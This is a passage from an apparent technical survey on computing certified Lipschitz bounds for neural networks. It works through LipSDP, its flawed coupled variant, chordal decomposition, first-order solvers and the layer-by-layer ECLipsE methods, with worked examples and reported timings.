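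They also require α to be at least 0, which excludes GELU, whose slopes run from about −0.13 to 1.13. The inequality doesn't need this restriction, and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states it for any finite interval. For slopes between −1 and 1, the inequality becomes q² ≤ p², which is the assumption behind the product bound.

### The program for one hidden layer

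Let u be the change in the network's input. The values entering the hidden neurons change by W₁u, because the biases cancel. Let q now be the vector of changes in the hidden neurons' outputs, so that the network's output changes by W₂q. The number √ρ is a Lipschitz bound if

‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖u‖²

for every u and q that the network can produce together. Describing those pairs exactly is too hard, so LipSDP uses only the slope inequalities. It multiplies the inequality for neuron k by 2tₖ, where tₖ is a nonnegative number called a multiplier, and adds the results. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix T, the sum for ReLU is

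2qᵀT(W₁u − q) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that

‖W₂q‖² − ρ‖u‖² + 2qᵀT(W₁u − q) ≤ 0

for all vectors u and q, including those that the network cannot produce. For a pair that the network does produce, the last term is at least 0, so the first two terms must add up to at most 0. Therefore ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖u‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

The left side of the condition can be written as zᵀMz, where z stacks u on top of q. For general slopes, the matrix M has four blocks:

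| | u | q |
|---|---|---|
| u | −ρI − 2αβ W₁ᵀTW₁ | (α + β) W₁ᵀT |
| q | (α + β) TW₁ | W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T |

The condition requires M to be negative semidefinite, which means that zᵀMz is never positive, or equivalently that no eigenvalue of M is positive. Every entry of M is linear in ρ and the multipliers, so their allowed values form a convex set, and finding the smallest allowed ρ is a semidefinite program.

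The proof works for any multipliers that satisfy the condition, even if they are not optimal. A user can therefore check a solver's answer by computing the largest eigenvalue of M. If it is slightly positive, which can happen with numerical solvers, ρ or the multipliers need a small adjustment before √ρ is a proven bound.

### Solving the two test networks by hand

In the ramp, both hidden neurons receive the same change u, and the output changes by q₁ − q₂. With both multipliers equal to 1, the left side of the condition is

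(q₁ − q₂)² − ρu² + 2q₁(u − q₁) + 2q₂(u − q₂) = (1 − ρ)u² − (q₁ + q₂ − u)².

For ρ = 1 this is minus a square, so it is never positive. The bound is 1, which is exact, whereas the product bound is 2.

In the split identity, the second neuron receives the change −u. With both multipliers equal to 2, the left side is

(q₁ − q₂)² − ρu² + 4q₁(u − q₁) + 4q₂(−u − q₂) = (4 − ρ)u² − (q₁ − q₂ − 2u)² − 2(q₁ + q₂)².

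This is never positive for ρ = 4, which gives a bound of 2, twice the true constant.

No other multipliers improve this bound. The values u = 1 and q = (1, −1) satisfy both slope inequalities, since each neuron has slope 1, and they change the output by 2, so any valid ρ must be at least 2² = 4. These values correspond to both gates being open at once. The program cannot rule this out because M, like the earlier weight-only bounds, does not contain the biases.

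The same argument applies to any ReLU network. The changes produced by any gate setting satisfy all the slope inequalities, so LipSDP's bound is never below the gate maximum.

Restricting the inputs to a region can remove some of these impossible cases. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the theorem to give each neuron its own slope interval. For x ≥ 0, the split identity's first neuron has slope 1 and its second has slope 0. With these intervals, the bound approaches 1 as the multipliers grow, but this local bound holds only for x ≥ 0.

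### Several hidden layers

For a deeper network, LipSDP adds the slope inequalities of every hidden layer. Let qᵢ be the change in the outputs of hidden layer i, let q₀ = u, and let Tᵢ hold the multipliers of that layer. For a ReLU network with m weight matrices, the condition is

‖Wₘqₘ₋₁‖² − ρ‖u‖² + Σᵢ 2qᵢᵀTᵢ(Wᵢqᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors u, q₁, …, qₘ₋₁, where the sum runs over the hidden layers. The proof is the same as before. With two hidden layers, the matrix is

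| | u | q₁ | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | −ρI | W₁ᵀT₁ | 0 |
| q₁ | T₁W₁ | −2T₁ | W₂ᵀT₂ |
| q₂ | 0 | T₂W₂ | W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂ |

The corners are zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes LipSDP as one large constraint of this form that determines all the multipliers at once. Faster solvers use the zeros to split this constraint into smaller pieces.

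LipSDP is never worse than the product bound, because one particular choice of multipliers reproduces that bound, as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out. Give every neuron in layer i the multiplier

tᵢ = ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖² · … · ‖Wₘ‖²,

and let t₀ be the square of the full product. Since 2qᵢᵀWᵢqᵢ₋₁ is at most ‖qᵢ‖² + ‖Wᵢ‖²‖qᵢ₋₁‖², the term for layer i is at most tᵢ₋₁‖qᵢ₋₁‖² − tᵢ‖qᵢ‖². When these limits are added, everything cancels except t₀‖u‖² at the start and −‖Wₘ‖²‖qₘ₋₁‖² at the end. The second of these offsets ‖Wₘqₘ₋₁‖², so the condition holds with ρ = t₀. The solver can then only lower ρ from there.

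Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with other methods on networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP gave smaller values than both SeqLip and the Combettes–Pesquet bound. Its values were also close to ‖W₆…W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and they concluded that the true constants must be close to this norm too.

That conclusion does not follow, because the norm of the multiplied matrices is a lower bound on the gate maximum but not on the true constant. The result shows only that LipSDP came close to the gate maximum on these networks. Measuring how far LipSDP's bound is from the true constant requires an exact method such as mixed-integer search.

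Fazlyab and colleagues certify classifiers with the √2 formula. LipSDP can also bound each score difference separately by replacing the last weight matrix with the difference of two of its rows, but covering every pair of classes in a ten-class network then takes 45 semidefinite programs.

### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

The program above is the variant called LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier for every hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer is faster because all neurons in a layer share a multiplier, so a network with five hidden layers has only five. Equal multipliers give the best bounds for both hand-solved networks, but sharing them generally makes the bound looser.

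Suppose a ReLU layer is placed between the earlier pair of layers, which multiply two coordinates by 10 and 1 and then by 1 and 10. The true constant is still 10 and the product bound is still 100. LipSDP-Neuron gives exactly 10, using the multipliers 1 and 100. With a single shared multiplier, the best bound is 50.5, reached when the multiplier is also 50.5. This bound is looser because the second coordinate needs a multiplier above 50 to offset its large output weight, while the best multiplier for the first coordinate is 1.

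With one hidden layer, even LipSDP-Layer is never worse than the Combettes–Pesquet average, which is 55 in this example. The shared multiplier turns all the slope inequalities into a single one,

qᵀ(W₁u − q) ≥ 0,

and a result called the S-lemma guarantees that LipSDP then finds the largest output change that this inequality allows. Rearranged, the inequality places q within ½‖W₁u‖ of ½W₁u. Combettes and Pesquet's bound follows from the same fact, but it estimates the two halves of q separately.

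Fazlyab and colleagues report the following computation times on a 9-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The deeper networks have 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| 1 | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 5 | 500 | 20.3 s | 3.4 s |
| 100, in pieces | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
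| 500, in pieces | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

For a network with one hidden layer, the running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons. Tripling the layer from 1,000 neurons to 3,000 makes LipSDP-Neuron 26 times slower.

The network with 50,000 neurons took only about 12 minutes because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces, bounded each one separately, and multiplied the results. The pieces share no weights, so a computer can process them in parallel. However, each split brings back the looseness of the product bound.

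### The coupled variant was wrong

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, and presented it as the most accurate. Besides the multipliers for single neurons, it has one for every pair. For neurons i and j, the additional inequality is

(qᵢ − qⱼ)((pᵢ − pⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the changes in the values entering the two neurons. If the inequality held, it could only tighten the bound.

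The idea behind it is that all neurons share one activation function, φ. At a single input, two neurons apply φ to two values, and the slope of φ between those values lies between α and β. But a Lipschitz bound concerns changes between two inputs, so the proof replaces φ with its shifted version, φ(z + δ) − φ(z), where z is the neuron's starting value and δ is the change in that value. It then applies the single-input result as if all neurons had the same shifted function. They generally don't, because they start from different values of z.

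Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the inequality with two ReLU neurons:

| | Value entering | Value leaving | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since p₁ − p₂ = 0.5 and q₁ − q₂ = −1, the left side is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The matrix form of the inequality doubles this to −3. The paper prints −2, which would be correct if the first neuron started at −1 instead of −1.5. The disproof still holds, because the inequality fails for any negative value.

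They also gave a complete network for which LipSDP-Network returns a false bound:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 it stays within 0.0843 of the cosine function. Pauli and colleagues therefore put its Lipschitz constant at about 1, and the steepest slope is in fact about 0.93. The values entering its two neurons always change by the same amount, so p₁ − p₂ is 0. With a multiplier of 1 for the pair and 0 for each single neuron, the condition for a bound is

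(q₁ − q₂)² − ρu² − 2(q₁ − q₂)² ≤ 0.

This holds for every ρ ≥ 0, including ρ = 0. The LipSDP-Network bound would therefore falsely imply that the network's output never changes, and any certificate based on it would have an infinite radius.

LipSDP-Network fails on the ramp in the same way. The ramp's two neurons receive equal changes and its output changes by q₁ − q₂, so LipSDP-Network returns 0 although the true constant is 1.

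Giving more weight to the single-neuron inequalities cannot fix the variant. For example, consider two ReLU neurons, where the first stays closed while its input rises by p₁ > 0, and the second is open and its input rises by 1. Both single-neuron inequalities then have the value 0, and the pair's inequality has the value −p₁. If no other neuron changes, any positive multiplier on the pair makes the total negative. The fix is therefore to drop the pairs and keep T diagonal.

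LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use only diagonal matrices, so the error does not affect their bounds or the times in the table. Fazlyab and colleagues also ran an experiment that coupled random pairs in a layer of 100 neurons, and the error leaves the values from that experiment unproven. The coupled variant can return 0 for a network with slope 1, so its closeness to the norm of the multiplied matrices, which they cited as a sign of accuracy, does not show that it is accurate.

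Later papers state the theorem with a diagonal T. One of them, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), notes the difference from the original. The repaired theorem also covers networks whose neurons use different activation functions.

### Couplings that do have a proof

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the original coupling does hold for the values entering and leaving ReLU neurons at a single input. Such constraints can help show that a recurrent network is stable, but they do not bound its Lipschitz constant.

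For changes between two inputs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove a new inequality that couples two neurons:

(p₁ − p₂)² + 2q₁q₂ ≥ 0.

Only the term q₁q₂ can be negative, and only when p₁ and p₂ have opposite signs. In that case q₁q₂ is at least p₁p₂, because neither neuron's output changes by more than its input does. The left side is therefore at least (p₁ − p₂)² + 2p₁p₂ = p₁² + p₂², which is never negative.

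They also determine every quadratic inequality that holds for changes in n ReLU neurons. Each neuron's incoming value can be positive or negative at each of the two inputs, which gives 4ⁿ sign patterns. Within one pattern every ReLU is linear, so the inequality reduces to a quadratic expression in the magnitudes of the 2n incoming values. The inequality is valid if, in every pattern, this expression is nonnegative for all nonnegative numbers, a property called copositivity.

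Testing a matrix for copositivity is hard. A practical substitute is to require that the matrix be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries, which is sufficient for copositivity but not always necessary. Even with this substitute, the method is limited to very small networks, because ten neurons already have about a million patterns.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested these inequalities on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. The product bound and the gate maximum in the table follow from the weights they list:

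| Method | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 2.53 | |
| LipSDP with diagonal T | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| LipSDP with the new pair inequality | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| LipSDP with all valid inequalities | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
| Gate maximum | 1.1817 | |
| Largest ratio in 10 million sampled pairs | 1.1817 | |

The new pair inequality made no difference here, but with the complete set the bound matched the sampled ratio, so it is exact to four decimal places. The excess of about 6% in ordinary LipSDP occurs because LipSDP combines several inequalities into one weighted sum, and the sum can permit changes that the separate inequalities rule out. Ignoring the biases cannot explain the excess, because the gate maximum ignores them too.

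Even the complete set of inequalities cannot lower the bound for the split identity. The inequalities must hold for every pair of incoming values, including pairs that open both gates, so the bound can't fall below the gate maximum of 2.

Couplings matter more for activation functions that process neurons in groups. MaxMin takes two values and returns the larger one first and the smaller one second. It never increases ℓ2 distances, so its constant is 1. LipSDP cannot handle it directly because each output depends on two values, but it can be rewritten with ReLUs:

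max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that LipSDP's best bound for this version is √2. The cause is the same as in the split identity. The slope inequalities allow both gates to be open at once, although this happens only at ties. If both were open, both outputs would equal x₁, and an input change of (1, 0) would produce an output change of (1, 1), which has length √2.

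The solution is to derive constraints from the sorting operation itself. Sorting a group of values never increases the distance between two inputs, and it leaves the group's sum unchanged. The first property gives an inequality for each group. The second gives equations relating the squared change in the sum before sorting, the squared change after sorting, and the product of the two changes. Because these are equations, their multipliers may be positive or negative. The resulting matrices have off-diagonal entries only between neurons in the same group.

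These constraints recover the constant of 1 for MaxMin. They also cover GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, and a similar set covers Householder activations, which either leave a group unchanged or reflect it across a plane. A MaxMin network needs as many multipliers as it has neurons, the same number as LipSDP-Neuron. In tests, dropping the multipliers for two of the three kinds of terms did not change the bounds, so the implementation omits them.

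## Making the semidefinite program work on larger networks

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and the solver finds one multiplier per neuron. An interior-point solver, the standard kind, needs on the order of A³ + A²B² operations for a matrix with A rows and B unknowns. With n hidden layers of m neurons each, A and B are both about nm, so *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) puts the total on the order of n⁴m⁴. Doubling either the depth or the width multiplies the work by about 16.

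On a laptop, LipSDP-Neuron took 44 seconds for a network with 10 layers of 80 neurons, counting the output layer as one of the layers, and 303 seconds for one with 20 layers. It did not finish within 15 minutes for 30 layers. LipSDP-Layer has only n unknowns, which reduces the work to about n³m³ when layers are wider than the network is deep. It handled a 30-layer network in 393 seconds but not a 50-layer one.

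Memory is the other obstacle. For 50,000 hidden neurons, a single dense matrix of this size takes 20 gigabytes.

Fazlyab's group cut deep networks into pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Sulehman and Mu (2024) point out in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that cutting between layers helps with depth but not with width, because each piece still contains full layers. They therefore also partition convolutional blocks across their width. The methods below avoid multiplying separate bounds.

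### Chordal decomposition

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use the zeros in LipSDP's matrix to replace the large constraint with one small constraint for each pair of neighbouring layers. They named the method Chordal-LipSDP because graph theorists call this pattern of zeros chordal.

For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1) is the sum of two copies of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), one in the top-left corner and one in the bottom-right. The copies overlap at the middle entry, where −1 and −1 add to −2. Each copy is negative semidefinite, so their sum is too.

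The converse also holds for chordal patterns. If the large matrix is negative semidefinite, the shared entries can be split so that every small matrix is negative semidefinite too. Chordal-LipSDP therefore gives the same bound as the program it decomposes. The small constraints remain linked because the solver must divide each shared block between two of them.

For a network with two inputs and 50 layers of 50 neurons, the decomposition splits one constraint with 2,452 rows into 49 constraints with at most 100 rows each. That was the largest network in the tests, which used random weights. Xue and colleagues found a clear speedup beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily at 10 or fewer, where handling many small constraints can take more time than the decomposition saves.

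Part of the paper relied on the disproved coupling between neurons. A parameter τ sets how many following neurons each neuron is coupled to, and the tests used values from 0 to 6. The computed Lipschitz estimates fell by at least an order of magnitude as τ increased, and the paper describes them as tighter. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only τ = 0 gives a certificate, so the lower estimates at larger τ are not evidence of accuracy. With τ = 0 the program is LipSDP-Neuron, and the decomposition remains valid.

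### First-order methods

*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the semidefinite constraint with a penalty for violating it. This turns the program into a minimization that PyTorch can run by gradient descent on a graphics processor. The implementation is called LipDiff.

For one hidden layer and a single output with weight row v, the method uses this matrix C:

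| | 1 | u | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Σₖ aₖμₖ + γ − ζ | 0 | v |
| u | 0 | −γI | W₁ᵀT |
| q | vᵀ | TW₁ | −2T − D |

Here aₖ is the squared length of row k of W₁, and D is the diagonal matrix of additional multipliers μₖ. All the unknowns (ζ, γ, the multipliers in T and the μₖ) must be nonnegative. The quantity to minimize is

ζ + R · max(0, λ), where R = 2 + Σₖ aₖ

and λ is the largest eigenvalue of C.

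Half of this quantity is a valid Lipschitz bound for any nonnegative values of the unknowns. To see why, take an input change u of length at most 1 and stack 1, u and q into a vector z. Each neuron satisfies qₖ² ≤ aₖ, so ‖z‖² ≤ R. Multiplying out zᵀCz gives 2vq − ζ plus terms that the slope inequalities and the limits on u and q make nonnegative. Therefore

2vq ≤ ζ + zᵀCz ≤ ζ + R · max(0, λ).

Gradient descent can thus stop at any time and still return a bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum gives exactly LipSDP's bound, including for deep networks. They also show how to start from the product bound, so any improvement during the run tightens it.

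To save time, LipDiff can approximate λ by the Lanczos method, which needs only products of C with vectors. Lanczos approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early can give a Lipschitz estimate that is too small, as with power iteration. The final value is a valid Lipschitz bound only if it is computed with a proven upper limit on λ.

Wang and colleagues' code page includes an example with an MNIST classifier that has 203,530 parameters, which matches one hidden layer of 256 neurons. A standard solver gave a Lipschitz bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds, while the first-order method with Lanczos gave 4.98 in 9.8 seconds. Their paper reports that the approach also scales to large ImageNet networks, which chordal methods cannot handle.

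LipDiff did much worse in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on deep random networks. With 80 neurons per layer, its values were 1.7 to 156 times the product bound, and for one network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, the ratio was 2.6 million. A run that starts from the product bound and keeps its lowest value cannot end above that bound, so these runs evidently did not benefit from that starting point.

The penalty factor R may explain the size of the errors. In a deep network, R contains products of the squared norms of earlier layers. If 20 layers each have norm 1.5, that product is about 11 million, so an eigenvalue of one millionth adds about 11 to the objective.

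### ECLipsE: passing a matrix from layer to layer

ECLipsE works through the network one layer at a time and never forms the large matrix. As before, u is the input change and qᵢ is the resulting change in the outputs of hidden layer i. After each layer, the method has a positive definite matrix Mᵢ for which

‖u‖² ≥ qᵢᵀMᵢqᵢ

for every pair of changes the network can produce. It starts with q₀ = u and M₀ = I, for which the two sides are equal.

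To move to the next layer, take the slope inequalities with multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Sᵢ:

2qᵢᵀSᵢ(Wᵢqᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

Subtracting a nonnegative number from the previous guarantee keeps it valid, so

‖u‖² ≥ qᵢ₋₁ᵀMᵢ₋₁qᵢ₋₁ − 2qᵢᵀSᵢ(Wᵢqᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ).

The right side still depends on qᵢ₋₁. It is smallest at qᵢ₋₁ = Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀSᵢqᵢ, and substituting this value gives a guarantee that involves only qᵢ, with

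Mᵢ = 2Sᵢ − SᵢFᵢSᵢ, where Fᵢ = WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ.

The multipliers must be small enough to keep Mᵢ positive definite. At the output, the squared Lipschitz bound ρ is the largest eigenvalue of WₘMₘ₋₁⁻¹Wₘᵀ.

Xu and Sivaranjani derive the recursion by factorizing LipSDP's matrix block by block. The decomposition is exact, so with the best multipliers it would give LipSDP's bound. But finding the best multipliers for all layers together means solving the original problem, so ECLipsE chooses them one layer at a time.

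Let κᵢ be the largest eigenvalue of Fᵢ. The square root of κᵢ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the network's input to the values entering layer i. ECLipsE chooses Sᵢ to minimize κᵢ₊₁, which requires a semidefinite program only as large as one layer. The computation grows as nm⁴, so it is linear in the depth n but still grows with the fourth power of the width m.

ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier s and solves no semidefinite programs. The smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ is then 2s − s²κᵢ, and it is largest at

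s = 1/κᵢ,

where it equals 1/κᵢ. This formula needs only standard matrix operations, and the work grows as nm³.

The ECLipsE-Fast bound is never worse than the product bound, and each hidden layer can improve on the product bound by a factor of at most √2. With this choice of s, the eigenvalues of Mᵢ lie between 1/κᵢ and 2/κᵢ, so κᵢ₊₁ is at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖²κᵢ and at least half of that. Taking square roots gives the factor of √2. For ten layers, the total improvement is at most a factor of about 23.

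### Where choosing layer by layer loses tightness

ECLipsE-Fast ignores the next layer's weights when it chooses a multiplier. For the ramp, F₁ is the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, so κ₁ = 2 and the method chooses s = ½. Any s below 1 is allowed and gives ρ = 1/s. The choice s = ½ therefore gives a bound of √2, while values of s close to 1 would give bounds close to the true constant of 1. ECLipsE takes the output weights into account and chooses s close to 1. With one hidden layer, it always matches LipSDP-Neuron.

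With more hidden layers, ECLipsE can optimize for a signal that later layers discard. Suppose a single input feeds two ReLU neurons with weight 1 each. In the next layer, one neuron receives 10 times the difference of their outputs and the other receives their sum. The network outputs only the sum, and all biases are zero. For positive inputs, the output is twice the input, so the true constant is 2, and LipSDP-Neuron also gives 2.

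ECLipsE chooses the first layer's multipliers to limit the large difference signal, which leaves the sum less tightly limited. Its bound is 10.05, about five times the true Lipschitz constant. ECLipsE-Fast gives the same bound, and the product bound is 20.

On Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, the loss was much smaller. Wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% larger. For 50 layers of 40 neurons, the results were:

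| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 260.8 | |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 137.0 | 499 s |
| ECLipsE | 137.4 | 28 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 190.5 | 216 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 191.7 | 0.04 s |

Xu and Sivaranjani also report values for the Combettes–Pesquet bound on smaller networks that are too low to be correct. They report it as the most accurate bound, at a little over half of LipSDP-Neuron's value. For a network with one hidden layer, the Combettes–Pesquet bound is the average of the product bound and another nonnegative number, so it is at least half the product bound. In one such network the product bound is 1.020, so the Combettes–Pesquet bound must be at least 0.510, but the reported value is 0.469. Doubling the values in the table reproduces LipSDP-Layer's bounds almost exactly, so the code probably omits a factor of 2.

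The same baseline took 159 seconds for 20 layers of 20 neurons, and Xue and colleagues say its computation grows exponentially with depth. But Combettes and Pesquet's recursion needs only 210 matrix norms for 20 layers. If the doubled values are correct, the baseline computed this way would be an alternative to ECLipsE-Fast that takes little compute and gives slightly tighter bounds.

### Other closed-form multipliers

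The recursion gives a valid bound for any positive multipliers that keep Mᵢ positive definite, which is equivalent to requiring that Sᵢ⁻¹ − ½Fᵢ be positive definite. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu use this freedom to derive several alternatives to ECLipsE-Fast:

- **ECLipsE-SN** multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's choice by a constant c between 0 and 2. For the ramp, the bound becomes √(2/c), which is 1.24 at c = 1.3 and approaches 1 as c approaches 2.
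- **ECLipsE-GC** gives neuron k the multiplier c divided by the sum of absolute values in row k of Fᵢ. The Gershgorin circle theorem, which limits eigenvalues using row sums, guarantees that this is allowed. A scaled variant, ECLipsE-GCS, weights the entries before adding them.
- **ECLipsE-Shift** treats the diagonal of Fᵢ exactly and uses a spectral norm only for the rest.

All of them take about as long as ECLipsE-Fast, so Syed and Hu suggest computing each one for several values of c and keeping the smallest bound. On four MNIST classifiers from the ECLipsE paper, ECLipsE-Shift gave the smallest bounds, 3% to 8% below those from ECLipsE-Fast. With 100 neurons per layer, the bound fell from 18.79 to 17.32. ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four classifiers but was best on deep random networks, where it lowered one bound from 74.57 to 67.64. The best c also varied. Setting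 it to 1.3 improved ECLipsE-SN's bounds on the MNIST networks but worsened them on the random ones.

The freedom in choosing multipliers also lets the recursion tolerate numerical errors. If power iteration underestimates κᵢ by less than half, ECLipsE-Fast's multiplier remains valid and only the tightness of the bound changes. But underestimating the final eigenvalue would invalidate the bound.

### Convolution and pooling

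A convolution is linear, so its full matrix could serve as Wᵢ in the recursion, as Xu and Sivaranjani suggest. But for the 64-channel layer described earlier, Mᵢ would be as large as the layer's full matrix.

*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats the network as a dynamical system in which each layer is a time step, and passes a matrix from layer to layer as ECLipsE does. It also treats the sliding of the kernel within a convolutional layer as a dynamical system, which gives a smaller description of the layer than writing out its full matrix.

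The one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, 1) shows how this works. As the window moves along the input, computing each output yₜ requires the new input uₜ and the two before it. Call those two earlier inputs the state xₜ. The method looks for a positive semidefinite matrix P such that, at every position,

xₜ₊₁ᵀPxₜ₊₁ − xₜᵀPxₜ ≤ ρuₜ² − yₜ².

Adding these inequalities over all positions cancels the intermediate states. The initial state is zero because of the padding, and the final term is nonnegative, so Σyₜ² ≤ ρΣuₜ². This makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound for any input length, while P is only 2 × 2. The smallest possible ρ is 16. The resulting bound of 4 equals the peak of the kernel's frequency response.

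For images, the state moves in two directions. The size of the constraint depends on the kernel and the number of channels, but not on the number of pixels. In two dimensions, the inequality is sufficient but not always necessary, so the resulting bound can exceed the peak. To apply the inequality to a deep network, the method replaces ρuₜ² and yₜ² with quadratic expressions with weights for the channels.

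Average pooling is a strided convolution, so it fits the same framework. Max pooling needs its own quadratic constraint. If the windows do not overlap, the squared change in each output is at most the sum of the squared changes in the inputs in its window. This inequality holds separately for each channel, so the recursion can carry one weight per channel through the layer, but it generally loses information about how different channels change together.

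### Residual layers

The framework of Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer also covers residual layers. Bounding such a block as a whole can capture the cancellation that AutoLip misses. Take the block x − ½ReLU(x), whose slope is always ½ or 1. Adding the bounds of its two branches gives 1.5. Let p be the change in its input and q the change in the ReLU's output, so the output of the block changes by p − ½q. Subtracting the slope inequality q(p − q) ≥ 0 from p² gives

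p² − q(p − q) = (p − ½q)² + ¾q² ≥ (p − ½q)².

The block's bound is therefore 1, which is exact. For ten such blocks in a row, the recursion still gives 1.

In a general residual block, the skip connection carries earlier changes forward along with the new ones. The constraint must therefore include both the block's input and its hidden neurons, and the simple formula for Mᵢ no longer applies. Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks to future work. Their later method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, adapts the recursion to local bounds.

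### MaxMin and GroupSort

MaxMin and GroupSort don't have a slope for each neuron, but their constraints also allow a layer-by-layer program. Suppose the values entering a group change by p and the values leaving it change by q. Since sorting preserves the sum and never increases ℓ2 distances, any nonnegative λ and any γ give

qᵀTq ≤ pᵀTp, where T = λI + γJ

and J is the matrix of ones. Each group has its own λ and γ, and placing the groups' matrices along a diagonal gives the matrix Tᵢ for layer i.

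In a network with m weight matrices, Pauli and colleagues use these inequalities to reduce the large constraint to separate blocks. Each of the following matrices must be negative semidefinite:

- W₁ᵀT₁W₁ − ρI for the first layer;
- Wᵢᵀ TᵢWᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁ for each later hidden layer;
- WₘᵀWₘ − Tₘ₋₁ for the output layer.

Together, these conditions ensure the squared output change is at most ρ‖u‖². Each block contains only one weight matrix, and neighbouring blocks share the multipliers in Tᵢ. The solver still optimizes all multipliers together, so it avoids the loss from choosing them greedily.

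The constraint on the sum can make a large difference to the bound. Suppose the first layer has rows (5.5, −4.5) and (−4.5, 5.5). It multiplies the difference between its two inputs by 10 and leaves their sum unchanged. MaxMin then sorts the values, and the output layer adds them and divides by √2. The product bound is 10. But sorting does not change the sum, so the network returns the sum of its inputs divided by √2, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Choosing λ = 0 and γ = ½ gives a bound of exactly 1.

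### Reported sizes and times

The table lists large tests for which the papers report a bound or a running time. Except for LipDiff's MNIST classifier, **all these networks have random weights**, so the ratios do not predict how much a method would improve the bound for a trained network. Depths include the output layer.

| Method | Network | Time | Ratio to product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron | 50 layers of 40 neurons | 499 s | 0.53 |
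| LipSDP-Layer | 50 layers of 60 neurons | 692 s | 0.81 |
| LipSDP-Layer, in pieces | 50 layers of 300 neurons | 612 s | 0.90 |
| Chordal-LipSDP, τ = 0 | 50 layers of 50 neurons | plotted only | same as LipSDP-Neuron |
| LipDiff | one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST | 9.8 s | – (1.03 times LipSDP's bound) |
| ECLipsE | 100 layers of 100 neurons | 189 s | 0.61 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 100 layers of 100 neurons | plotted only | 0.71 |
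| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | 15.6 s | 0.91 |

Ratios from different networks are not directly comparable. On the network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast's ratio was 0.78. In the 50-layer tests, its ratio rose with width, from 0.62 with 20 neurons per layer to 0.91 with 1,000. At 1,000 neurons per layer, replacing the product bound with ECLipsE-Fast's bound would enlarge a certified radius by only about 10%.

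## Polynomial optimization and bounds for the ℓ∞ norm

LipSDP and its faster variants bound the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, but much of the work on adversarial examples limits perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm. The usual way to convert an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound is to multiply it by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This conversion is exact if the network outputs the sum of its inputs, but it can be loose for other networks. For example, if a network outputs just one of its 784 input pixels, its Lipschitz constant is 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives a bound of 28.

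Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, converted LipSDP's bounds in this way for random networks with one hidden layer, and the converted bounds were too large to fit on their plots. Their own method bounds the ℓ∞ constant directly by treating it as the maximum of a polynomial.

### The norm of the gradient as a polynomial

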